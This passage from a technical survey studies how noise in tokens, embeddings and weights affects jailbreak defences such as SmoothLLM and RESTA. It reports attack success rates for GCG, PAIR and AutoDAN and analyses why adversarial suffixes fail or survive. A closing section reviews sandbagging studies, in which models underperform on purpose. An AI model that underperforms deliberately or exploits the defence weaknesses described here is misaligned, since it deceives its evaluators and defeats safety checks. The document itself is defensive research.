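To calculate $r$, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, and always works otherwise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success didn't drop to zero at any threshold. It followed a curve of the form

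$$\text{success}(i) = a e^{-bi} + c,$$

where $i$ is the number of changed characters. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with scattered changes, the fit was $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$. This gives a success rate of 6% after five changes and 2% after ten. Changing a continuous block did less damage, with $b = 0.112$ and a success rate of about 10% after ten changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the exponential shape by assuming that each change has an independent probability $p$ of hitting a critical character. The attack then survives $i$ changes with probability $(1-p)^i$, so $b = -\ln(1-p)$. For scattered changes, $p$ is 0.31. They suggest that a block does less damage because it sometimes misses the critical tokens or falls outside the suffix.

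The number of damaged tokens may be enough to explain the difference. A suffix with 20 tokens and 100 characters averages five characters per token. Ten scattered changes would damage about eight tokens, but a block of ten would damage only two or three. In both cases, the fitted decay implies roughly a one-in-three chance of failure per damaged token. If every token were essential, a single damaged token would always make the suffix fail, so the figure of 0.12 overstates how fragile these suffixes are.

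The exponential curve is consistent with both arguments. It could arise because about a third of the tokens are essential, or because all tokens contribute equally and most suffixes have thin margins, with progressively fewer having wider ones. Damaging copies of the same suffix in different places would distinguish the two explanations. The result should depend on which tokens the changes hit if some are essential, but mainly on how many they hit if the margin matters most.

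The constant $c$ is the success rate that remains no matter how many characters change. It may reflect requests the model would answer without any suffix, as well as errors by the judge.

### Adding noise to the token embeddings

Changing a character replaces one token with others, which is a large and irregular jump in embedding space. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, instead left the text alone and added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings. Their defence, RESTA, has five steps:

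1. Look up the embeddings for the whole prompt and make ten copies.
2. In each copy, add independent noise to every embedding in the user's message. The system prompt and the template stay clean.
3. Predict the next token from each copy, and append the most common prediction to all ten. The embeddings of these reply tokens stay clean.
4. Repeat until the reply has 20 tokens, keeping the same noise throughout.
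5. Continue the reply from the original prompt without noise.

In the last step, the model receives the undamaged suffix again, but the defence can still work because the first 20 tokens of the reply usually determine whether the rest is a refusal. This fits the finding by Ben-Tov and colleagues that a suffix acts mainly just before the reply begins.

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on ready-made attack prompts. PAIR is a semantic jailbreak in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request. The random-search attack combines a handwritten template with a machine-optimised string. In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian draws, and its scale depends on the type of noise.

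| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 94% | 7% | 9% ($\sigma = 0.8$), 2% ($\sigma = 1.0$) |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 84% | 66% | 50% ($\sigma = 0.4$), 30% ($\sigma = 1.0$) |
| Vicuna-13B, random search | 96% | 68% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, random search | 69% | 0% | 0% |

The fairest comparison is at $\sigma = 1.0$, where the GCG and PAIR prompts received the same noise along each embedding. About 2% of the GCG attacks that had worked without noise still worked, compared with 36% of the PAIR attacks. The random-search result on Vicuna fits this pattern if the handwritten template still has some effect after noise disables the optimised string. On Llama 2, the template may have been too weak to work alone.

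The noise also made the model less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 61.5% to 57.7% at $\sigma = 0.8$ and 50.3% at $\sigma = 1.0$. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 47% to 31.4% and 27.5% at the same noise levels.

The judge received only the model's answer, so it may have counted off-topic or broken text as safe. But a general breakdown in the model's output can't explain the GCG result, because 30% of the PAIR prompts still produced harmful answers under the same noise.

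### The length of the noise

Hase and colleagues compared four kinds of noise. For an embedding $e$ with direction $\hat e = e/\lVert e\rVert$, and a vector $z$ of independent Gaussian draws, they added one of the following:

| Noise | Vector added | Range of $\sigma$ | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | $z$ | 0.01–0.04 | 0.7–2.9 |
| Orthogonal | $z$ without its component along $\hat e$ | 0.01–0.04 | 0.7–2.9 |
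| Hard directional | $z_1\hat e$ | 0.2–1.2 | 0.2–1.2 |
| Soft directional | $z_i\hat e_i$ in each coordinate $i$ | 0.5–2.5 | 0.5–2.5 |

Over each range, the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna fell from almost its undefended level to about zero. The $\sigma$ values were 20 to 30 times smaller for isotropic noise than for hard directional noise along the embedding, but this ratio doesn't measure the model's relative sensitivity, because the same $\sigma$ gives noise of different lengths. Isotropic noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of Vicuna-13B's 5,120 dimensions, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{5120}$, or 72 times $\sigma$. Hard directional noise has only one random component, with a typical length of $\sigma$.

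When we compare lengths, most of the gap disappears and the order reverses. Hard directional noise is as effective as isotropic noise 2.4 to 3.6 times as long.

Despite its name, soft directional noise is almost entirely perpendicular to the embedding. It multiplies each coordinate of $\hat e$ by a separate random number, and the positive and negative contributions along $\hat e$ mostly cancel. For an embedding with Gaussian coordinates, the remaining component along $\hat e$ is only about 2% of the noise's length. This may be why soft directional noise needs about the same length as isotropic noise to have the same effect. Orthogonal noise is isotropic noise with one of its 5,120 dimensions removed, so those two should behave almost identically, as they did.

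Even with the strongest isotropic noise in this range, matching each noisy vector to the nearest entry in the embedding table would probably recover the whole suffix. If embeddings have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, any two are about 1.41 apart, so a noisy embedding would have to move 0.71 towards another before it was closer to the wrong token. At $\sigma = 0.04$, it typically moves 0.04 in that direction.

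The suffix is still readable in this sense, but the attack fails because the noise stops the model from responding to the tokens in the exact way the attack requires.

### Does noise along the embedding flip its sign?

Hard directional noise does something unusual to a token. Adding $z_1\hat e$ only rescales the embedding:

$$e + z_1\hat e = \left(1 + \frac{z_1}{\lVert e\rVert}\right)e.$$

Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so it normalises each token's vector before the first layer processes it. Normalisation undoes any change in the vector's length but not a change of sign. If $z_1$ is below $-\lVert e\rVert$, the embedding points the opposite way, and the first layer receives the exact negative of its noise-free input. This happens with probability $\Phi(-\lVert e\rVert/\sigma)$.

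Hard directional noise may therefore work by making a few tokens unrecognisable while leaving the rest nearly intact. This is an inference from the formula, and Hase and colleagues did not test it. With embeddings of length 1, the figures would be:

| $\sigma$ | Chance that a token flips | Chance that none of 20 tokens flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 3% |

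The last two values in the right-hand column are close to the measured success rates of 9% and 2%, but the match may be a coincidence. If the embeddings had length 1.5, the chance that no token flips at $\sigma = 0.8$ would be 54% instead of 11%. The calculation also ignores the vote, and it assumes that every token is essential, which the experiments with changed characters contradict.

Rescaling could also matter without a change of sign. Each layer adds its update to the embedding itself, not to the normalised version, so a token whose embedding has shrunk almost to zero contributes less to the later residual stream. To test whether flipped signs cause the failures, someone could apply the same rescaling but always keep the sign positive. If the suffix still worked, flipped signs would be the likely cause.

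The explanation would also account for the difference between GCG and PAIR. If 16% of the tokens were flipped, readers could still follow a PAIR prompt such as a story about a fictional crime, but a GCG suffix would usually fail because it depends on the combined effect of its tokens.

### Where smoothing fails

Nonsense suffixes and semantic jailbreaks aren't completely distinct. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) asked Vicuna-13B to paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. In 83 cases, the paraphrase turned the suffix into a recognisable instruction, such as a request for a particular format, tone or programming language. People shown one of the model's answers and two such paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

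The suffix's readable meaning is evidently not enough for the attack to work. When Ji and colleagues gave Vicuna several paraphrased copies of each prompt and took a vote, GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 12%. The paraphrases often preserved the suffix's hidden instruction but replaced its exact tokens.

Their full defence, *semantic smoothing*, uses a small trained network to choose among seven kinds of rewriting for each prompt, including summarising, translating and correcting the spelling. On Vicuna, the defence cut the attack success rate from 100% to 2% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN, another semantic jailbreak. A summary can remove the fictional story that makes a semantic jailbreak work, which random noise is unlikely to do. When attackers optimised their prompts against the defended model, the success rates rose to 34% for PAIR and 42% for AutoDAN.

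Newer models and other prompts gave much worse results. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 semantic jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Among the defences were SmoothLLM, semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens and asks the model to fill them in. The table gives the attack success rates:

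| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

Differences between models were much larger than the average effect of any of these defences. Two models accounted for almost all the successful attacks, and the low mean for self-denoised smoothing came entirely from Granite.

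Pratap and colleagues suggest that changing characters made attacks on Phi-4 more successful because it disturbed the surface wording that the model's refusals depend on but left the attack's meaning intact. The rise in attack success on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because the audit compares 30 pairs of models and defences without correcting for the number of tests. However, attack success on Phi-4 rose under all three smoothing methods.

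The voting step could also explain some of the rise. If a prompt produces a harmful answer on 70% of noisy copies, at least six of ten copies will produce one 85% of the time. The vote would then make the attack more reliable even if the noise had not weakened refusal. Publishing the result for each copy would show which explanation is right.

### What a returning refusal implies

A prompt with an adversarial suffix still contains the harmful request. If noise erased the refusal signal before it erased the suffix's effect, the model would keep complying. So if noise turns a compliant answer into a coherent refusal, the refusal signal must have survived that noise.

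With RESTA at $\sigma = 1.0$, only 2% of the GCG prompts on Vicuna-13B led to harmful answers. This limits the popular argument that noise erases the refusal signal first, because harmful answers should then have remained common when noise disabled the suffix. Some of the other answers may have been confused or evasive instead of refusals, but the noise did not make the model answer everything.

Voting makes the limit less strict. If each of ten noisy copies independently had a 20% chance of starting a harmful answer, a majority (six or more) would do so in 0.6% of cases. The final answers could then look safe even if noise had seriously weakened refusal in each copy. RESTA votes on each token separately, so this calculation is only approximate.

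The effect also depends on where the noise is added. RESTA adds noise before the first layer and leaves the template tokens at the end of the prompt clean, so the model can still form its refusal signal there. When Gu and colleagues added noise to the middle layers at those tokens, the model often failed to refuse even without a suffix. Such noise would therefore often fail to restore refusal even if it disabled the suffix.

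## How much meaning and ability survive

Noise strong enough to disable an adversarial suffix can leave a model still able to answer ordinary requests, though less well. The size of the drop depends on what a test counts as meaning. In the request "Write a three-sentence email in French asking my landlord to repair the boiler, and don't mention the rent," the *topic* is a household repair. The *exact wording* is this particular string of words, which any paraphrase would change. The *instruction details* are the length, the language and the ban on mentioning rent. *Reasoning ability* is the model's capacity to work through a problem, not part of the request, and noise could damage it even if the model read every word correctly.

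A perturbation can affect meaning and ability to different degrees. A model that loses the exact wording of a request may still write a good email, but one that misses the word "don't" will write about the right topic and get the email wrong.

### High variance is not the same as meaning

Premise 3 could apply to meaning as easily as to refusal if meaning lay in low-variance directions. Two studies suggest that the highest-variance directions often carry something other than meaning.

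In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) modified word2vec and GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. They subtracted the mean vector and then deleted the two or three directions with the most variance, out of 300. Cosine similarities between words then matched people's similarity ratings better in 13 of 14 comparisons, with an average improvement of 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The top two directions largely encoded how common a word is.

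In a toy example of how a frequency direction can hide meaning, the first coordinate stands for frequency and the second for meaning. "Car" is at (5, 2), "automobile" at (−5, 2) and "cat" at (5, −2). The cosine between "car" and "cat" is 0.72, and between "car" and "automobile" it is −0.72. Deleting the first coordinate changes these cosines to −1 and 1, respectively. Isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 1 would confuse vehicles with animals, which are 4 apart, about 2% of the time, but would almost never confuse common words with rare ones, which are 10 apart.

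Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a similar mismatch in the activations of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine similarity. Three of 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it in GPT-2's last layer, and one coordinate accounted for over 99% in two layers of XLNet. When they deleted a single coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones.

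The dominant coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. To test whether the models relied on them, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted words changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates changed the predictions very little. In BERT, the mismatch between the coordinates' dominance and their effect on predictions was milder. Each coordinate was zeroed after normalisation, so a very large value had already affected the scale of all the others.

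They then gave every coordinate the same weight by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities now agreed better with human ratings in nearly every layer, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. The representations already contained the information about word meaning, but the raw cosine obscured it.

A dominant coordinate, like a shared mean vector, makes noise look smaller than it is. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 together have a length of about 21. At a relative noise level $c$ of 0.1, the noise vector has a length of 18, almost as long as the rest of the activation without that coordinate.

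Some high-variance directions evidently carry meaning. In Guda's experiments on much larger models, disturbing the directions of greatest difference between prompts often changed the task the model was carrying out. Mu and Viswanath's results don't show that meaning lies in the directions with the least variance, because they deleted at most three of 300 directions, and the meaning could lie mainly in the next few dozen by variance.

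The gain from deleting top directions may also reflect how cosine similarity works more than how language models work. Cosine similarity gives large coordinates more weight whether or not they matter, but a trained network can learn to ignore them. This would fit Ding and colleagues' finding that making transformers more isotropic brings no consistent benefit. Their most forceful method lowered a summarisation model's score from 38.2 to about 37.4.

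### Topic and wording in noisy sentence embeddings

Privacy research compares topic and wording more cleanly. Search systems often store each text as a single vector, called a *sentence embedding*, and find relevant texts by comparing vectors. Someone who steals the vectors may be able to reconstruct the texts, so one proposed defence is to add Gaussian noise to the vectors before storing them.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that guesses a text, embeds the guess and revises it by comparing that embedding with the target. At its most thorough setting, the decoder recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. The researchers then tested a faster setting on noisy 768-dimensional embeddings from the retrieval model GTR-base.

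| Standard deviation of noise | Approximate $c$ | Retrieval quality (NDCG@10) | Recovered wording (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

NDCG@10 measures how high the relevant documents rank among the first ten results, and BLEU measures how many short runs of words the recovered text shares with the original. The values of $c$ come from a later paper, *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which reports an average cosine of 0.918 between clean and noisy GTR-base embeddings at a noise standard deviation of 0.01. Noise perpendicular to a vector gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, so $c$ is about 0.43 at that noise level.

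At that level, the search engine worked almost as well as before, while the decoder lost most of the wording. Retrieval still works because each similarity score depends on only one projection of the stored vector, the one onto the query. Noise shifts that score by about $c/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016, which can reorder only documents that were nearly tied. With ten times as much noise, the shift is 0.16, and retrieval fails. Reconstructing a sentence depends on many finer distinctions, and noise can spoil any of them.

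But the noisy vectors still contained most of the wording. Morris and colleagues had trained their decoder on clean embeddings and warned that training on noisy ones might help. Wang and colleagues tried this, but training on noisy embeddings alone raised BLEU only to 19, partly because the method compares a noisy target with a noisy embedding of its own guess. As the guess gets closer to the truth, the real difference shrinks, but the difference between the two noise vectors stays at about 0.39.

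They therefore removed some of the noise first, with a small network trained only on noisy embeddings. If $y$ is a noisy embedding, $h(y)$ the network's output and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the training loss is

$$\lVert h(y) - y\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y) - d\sigma^2.$$

The divergence, $\mathrm{div}\,h$, sums the rates at which each output coordinate changes with the matching input coordinate. For Gaussian noise, the loss equals, on average, the squared distance between the network's output and the clean embedding, even though the formula doesn't use that embedding. For example, if a network returns its input unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is $d$, so the loss is $d\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the noise.

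| Decoder | Embeddings tested | BLEU | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean embeddings | Clean | 62.5 | 87 |
| Trained on clean embeddings | Noisy | 13.5 | 50 |
| Trained on noisy embeddings | Noisy | 19.2 | 58 |
| With noise removal | Noisy | 48.8 | 77 |

Even the decoder trained without noise got about half the words right on word overlap, which ignores order, so it still recovered much of the vocabulary when it could no longer reproduce the phrasing. On a separate set of toxic prompts, the full method scored 89 on word overlap with noise, the same as the ordinary decoder scored without noise. Some of the recovered wording probably comes from the decoder's learned probabilities for different sentences rather than from the vector.

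Anisotropy helps this kind of recovery. If clean vectors hardly vary in some direction, most of a noisy vector's deviation from the mean in that direction must be noise, and a denoiser can shrink it. If the signal has variance $\lambda$ along a direction and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best linear denoiser multiplies the deviation by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. It keeps 90% of the deviation where the signal has nine times the variance of the noise, and 10% where the ratio is reversed. Later layers of a language model could learn something similar, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

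They also found that when they trained the denoiser together with the decoder, the denoiser's output ended up a little further from the clean embedding, but the decoder recovered more of the text. Evidently the direction of the remaining error, as well as its length, affected how much text the decoder could recover.

A rival method, from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), searches for any text whose embedding lies close to the target. The paper reports that the method can invert noisy embeddings as long as they remain useful for retrieval. When Wang and colleagues tested it on GTR-base, the recovered texts had an average cosine of 0.86 with the originals but a BLEU score of only 1.3. The topic may have survived without the wording, but the search may instead have found odd strings that happen to have similar embeddings, so the cosine alone doesn't prove that a reader would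 recognise the topic.

A sentence embedding is the final output of a computation and represents a whole passage as one vector. A chat model has a vector for every token and keeps processing them, which gives it more chances to both recover information obscured by noise and make errors.

### Redundancy across tokens

In the email to the landlord, several words indicate the topic, including "landlord", "repair" and "boiler", so a model that misses one can usually infer the topic from the others. But only one word specifies the language, and only one specifies the length.

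Suppose noise leaves each token readable with the same probability, independently of the others. Suppose also that the model needs at least two of the five topical words to identify the topic, three particular words to follow the instructions, and all 20 tokens to reproduce the wording.

| Content | Each token readable 90% of the time | Each token readable 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Topic (two of five words) | 99.95% | 91% |
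| Instruction details (three particular words) | 73% | 22% |
| Exact wording (all 20 tokens) | 12% | 0.004% |

All three kinds of content in this example use the same tokens with the same noise and differ only in how many readings have to be right, so variance does not explain their order. A GCG suffix is closer to exact wording than to topic in how many readings have to be right.

One word can also determine whether a request is harmful. For example, noise made the looped model Ouro misread harmful requests as harmless.

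The independence assumption fits noise drawn separately for each token. Adding one fixed random vector to every token gives five topical words the same error, so they don't provide five independent readings of the topic. But it also leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, which may preserve whatever depends on contrasts within the text.

Models also repair damaged words. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) describes earlier work on words split into several tokens. Within the first few layers, attention gathers the fragments at the position of the last one, and the multilayer perceptrons then produce a vector close to the word's single-token embedding. This repair draws on neighbouring tokens, so it should work best when noise damages only some of them.

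### Instruction details under embedding noise

The best available figures for instruction details are the usefulness scores that Hase and colleagues report for Vicuna-13B under RESTA, with noise along each embedding's own direction:

| Noise ($\sigma$) | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| 0.4 | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| 0.8 | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 50.3% | 27.5% |

At the highest noise level, the model had lost 41% of its IFEval score but only 18% of its AlpacaEval score. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word count. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4o chooses between the model's answer and a stored answer from Vicuna-13B for each of 805 ordinary requests. An answer can miss a word count and still read well, so the noise seems to have destroyed detail while preserving the topic.

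Part of the gap comes from the scoring. IFEval counts a prompt as passed only if the answer follows every instruction in it. If a prompt has three instructions and the model follows each one 80% of the time, it passes 51% of the time. If noise lowers that 80% by an eighth, to 70%, the pass rate falls by a third, to 34%. A score of 50% on AlpacaEval means that the answers are as good as the stored ones, not that half the quality has gone.

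Both scores also overstate how much survives the noise. RESTA uses the noisy prompt for only the first 20 tokens of the reply, and these tests allow replies of up to 1,024 tokens (IFEval) or 2,048 tokens (AlpacaEval). The model generates the rest from the prompt without noise, so it can recover from an awkward opening. The vote over ten noisy copies also hides some errors in the opening.

A comparison by Hase and colleagues roughly shows how much the clean continuation helps. SmoothLLM, which has no clean continuation, scored 27.8% on AlpacaEval and 24% on IFEval when it changed 10% of the characters. A version of RESTA that changed characters instead of embeddings, and returned to the clean prompt after 20 tokens, scored 47.5% and 31.4%. The whole difference can't be attributed to the clean continuation, because this version also changed only 8% of the characters, in blocks, and voted on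 each token separately.

The first 20 tokens matter more for some instructions than for others. A reply that begins in the wrong language or format has already broken the instruction, whatever follows, but the model can more easily recover from a bad start and meet a word limit. To measure what survives the noise itself, a researcher would have to keep the prompt noisy for the whole reply and score each type of instruction separately.

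### Knowledge tests and reasoning under activation noise

The random vectors that weakened refusal seem to leave general knowledge almost untouched. Korznikov and colleagues report that at $c = 0.75$, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects.

They chose that noise level for its small effect on MMLU, so the small loss partly reflects that choice. The measurement still shows that some noise levels measurably weaken refusal while barely changing a knowledge score, but it doesn't establish that the model's other abilities were equally well preserved.

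Multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure of how much ability survives. The model only has to rank the correct option above three others, so noise can change its internal state considerably without changing which option comes first. Random guessing scores 25%. The answer is also usually a single letter, so errors have little chance to build up as they do over a long reply.

Net accuracy can hide changes too. Suppose a model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly, and noise then makes 40 right answers wrong and 33 wrong answers right. The score falls by only 0.7 points, although 73 results changed. Counting changes in both directions would be a more sensitive test.

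The refusal experiment, by contrast, judged whole replies to requests that may have been close to the model's refusal boundary. A fairer comparison would give the model harmless requests that need equally long replies, add the same random vectors, and have a judge check whether each reply still does what the user asked.

Reasoning is a harder test than a multiple-choice question, because each step depends on the ones before it. Shahani and colleagues report that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, remained largely intact under Gaussian noise in the activations, even as harmful output rose. If this result holds generally, it is stronger evidence than an MMLU score that noise can damage refusal without damaging ability.

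The reasoning-trained versions of Ouro mostly skipped their reasoning under embedding noise at $c = 2$. That noise was stronger relative to the vectors than in Korznikov and colleagues' main tests, and it entered before the first layer, so the results don't contradict each other. But reasoning survives, at best, only at some noise levels and when the noise is added at some places in the model.

### The same text in different tokens

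Wolf and colleagues measured topic and refusal in the same model, at the same layer and under the same disturbance. They changed how the text was split into tokens rather than adding noise to any vector.

A tokeniser normally splits a text in one fixed way, but many other splits produce the same characters. "Hotwire" might be split into "Hot" and "wire", or into "H", "ot", "w" and "ire". A reader would see no change, but the model receives different embeddings and a longer sequence.

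The researchers trained two probes on the last layer of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, using prompts split into tokens in the normal way. One probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other assigns a harmful prompt to one of six topics. The researchers then tested both probes on 63 new harmful prompts, split normally, at random, or in a way that a search had chosen to defeat refusal. The random splits added as many tokens as the searched ones.

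| How the prompt was split | Classed as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 100% | 76% |
| At random | 60% | 57% |
| By adversarial search | 32% | 59% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time, so random splitting removed about half of the topic probe's advantage over guessing. It also made the refusal probe misclassify 40% of the harmful prompts. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, the model also gave unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts, compared with none for the normal split.

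The adversarial search halved the refusal probe's score again but left the topic score at its level after random splitting. The model could still represent a prompt's topic while no longer representing the prompt as something to refuse.

The refusal signal may have weakened less under random splitting than the table suggests. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because all 63 prompts were harmful and a probe that labelled every prompt harmful would score 100%. Both probes also kept the cut-offs learned from normal prompts, so a general shift towards the harmless side could explain some of the refusal probe's errors. Refitting a probe on randomly split prompts would settle this.

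For the adversarial splits, Wolf and colleagues showed that the later steps of refusal still worked. When they added the refusal direction at layer 16 for 80 prompts that had produced unsafe answers, the model refused 79% of them. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals.

They also removed much of the weakness by fine-tuning copies of the model to respond to oddly split prompts as the original had to normal ones. When the training data included both harmful and harmless prompts, the original refusal probe again recognised between 79% and 98% of the attacked prompts, depending on the training method. With harmless prompts alone, it recognised only 33%, although training had removed about three-quarters of the distance between the activations for oddly split harmful prompts and those for their normal versions. Activations can therefore move much closer to normal overall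 while the reading that matters for refusal stays wrong.

Ordinary spelling errors had a similar effect. Replacing eight random characters in each harmful prompt raised the untrained model's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. SmoothLLM uses the same kind of change to disable adversarial suffixes, so on a model like this one it could also weaken refusal of the underlying request. This supports Pratap and colleagues' explanation of why smoothing made attacks on Phi-4 more successful.

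## Random changes to weights, precision and sampling

Randomness can also enter a model through its weights, the rounding of its numbers, or the sampling of each output token. Noise in the weights is the most similar of these to noise in the activations.

### Noise in a weight matrix

Suppose a matrix $W$ multiplies an input vector $x$, and an experimenter adds a noise matrix $N$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. The output changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + Nx$. Coordinate $i$ of the change is

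$$(Nx)_i = \sum_j N_{ij}x_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \tau^2\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

Every output coordinate has the same variance, and the coordinates are independent because each uses a different row of $N$. Weight noise is therefore isotropic at the matrix's output, regardless of the direction of $x$.

The same $N$ acts on every token. For a second input $y$, the covariance between matching coordinates of $Nx$ and $Ny$ is $\tau^2\, x\cdot y$, so their correlation is

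$$\frac{\tau^2\, x\cdot y}{\tau\lVert x\rVert\;\tau\lVert y\rVert} = \cos(x, y).$$

When the cosines between inputs are near 0.9, weight noise acts almost like adding the same random vector to every token. For input vectors of length 64 and $\tau = 0.01$, the noise in each output coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.64. The inputs' shared mean contributes 0.61 of this, identically for every token, and each input's remainder contributes 0.20 (the variances add). Because the shared shift differs between noisy copies of the model, one copy may refuse too much and another too little.

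In some Llama and Mistral models, the last tokens of different prompts have a cosine of 0.2, at which the shared part falls to 0.29 and the individual part rises to 0.57. These cosines describe the residual stream, so they apply to the matrices that read from it. The matrices that write to it take other inputs, whose cosines may differ. Noise in the embedding table instead gives each vocabulary entry its own random vector, which recurs wherever that token appears.

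### Models made to underperform

The best-known experiment with weight noise concerns *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues reasoned that noise should lower an honest model's score but might raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever keeps it low.

They made models underperform in three ways. They instructed most of the models to answer incorrectly. Two were *password-locked*, meaning fine-tuning had taught them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. They asked Mistral Large to do its best, but included a developer note warning that it would not be deployed if it did well at arithmetic.

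Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.01, usually in steps of 0.0001, and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. The table shows some of their improvement ratios, which are the best score of any noisy copy divided by the score without noise. AI2 contains school science questions, WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
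|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Instruction | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | Instruction | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AI2 | Instruction | 2.74 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developer note | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Picking the best of several hundred noisy copies inflates any ratio. Selection can't explain the gains, though, because the honest models went through the same selection and their average ratio never exceeded 1.14. But because of selection, a typical noisy copy recovers less than the table suggests. On three of the models, the best score kept rising as the researchers tried more noise draws at one level, up to 100.

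For the password-locked models and Mistral Large, Tice and colleagues added the noise through an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product has rank 8. They treat this as equivalent to adding noise to every weight, and the two methods gave similar scores on Llama-3-8B. But in any one draw, rank-8 noise can change a matrix's output in only eight directions, so it isn't the isotropic noise the derivation describes.

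### Is suppression more fragile than ability?

A rising score doesn't by itself show that noise breaks suppression more easily than ability, because the score can rise even when noise damages both equally. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions when honest and 10% when told to underperform. Noise removes its ability on 30% of questions, where it then guesses, and independently removes the suppression on 30%. The honest score falls to 63.5%, but the suppressed score rises to 29%, which is 2.9 times its original value. Guessing supplies 7.5 points of the new score.

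The suppression may also be cruder than it looks. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told Llama-3-8B to do badly on 2,000 questions with ten options each. The model chose option E about half the time, even after Cacioli rotated the options. With rotated options, its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. The model seems to have lowered its score mainly by favouring certain letters, and noise could raise the score by disturbing that preference. Two other small models barely followed the instruction, so the result may not generalise.

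The gains on GSM8K cannot come from guessing or favouring one answer letter, because the model has to work out a number. Two noisy copies of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems, while the model without noise solved two-thirds. Some noise therefore did break the suppression and leave the ability intact. Those two copies never mentioned the developer note's incentives in their reasoning. Deleting one phrase from the system prompt also restored full performance, so the noise may simply have made the model overlook a detail of a long prompt. Embedding noise similarly damaged instruction details more than topic.

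Suppression from training more closely resembles refusal, and later results for it are much weaker. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested two versions of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to underperform on particular tasks. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on those tasks and 1.04 on tasks where the models performed well. For models that had only been told to underperform, the ratio was about 2.

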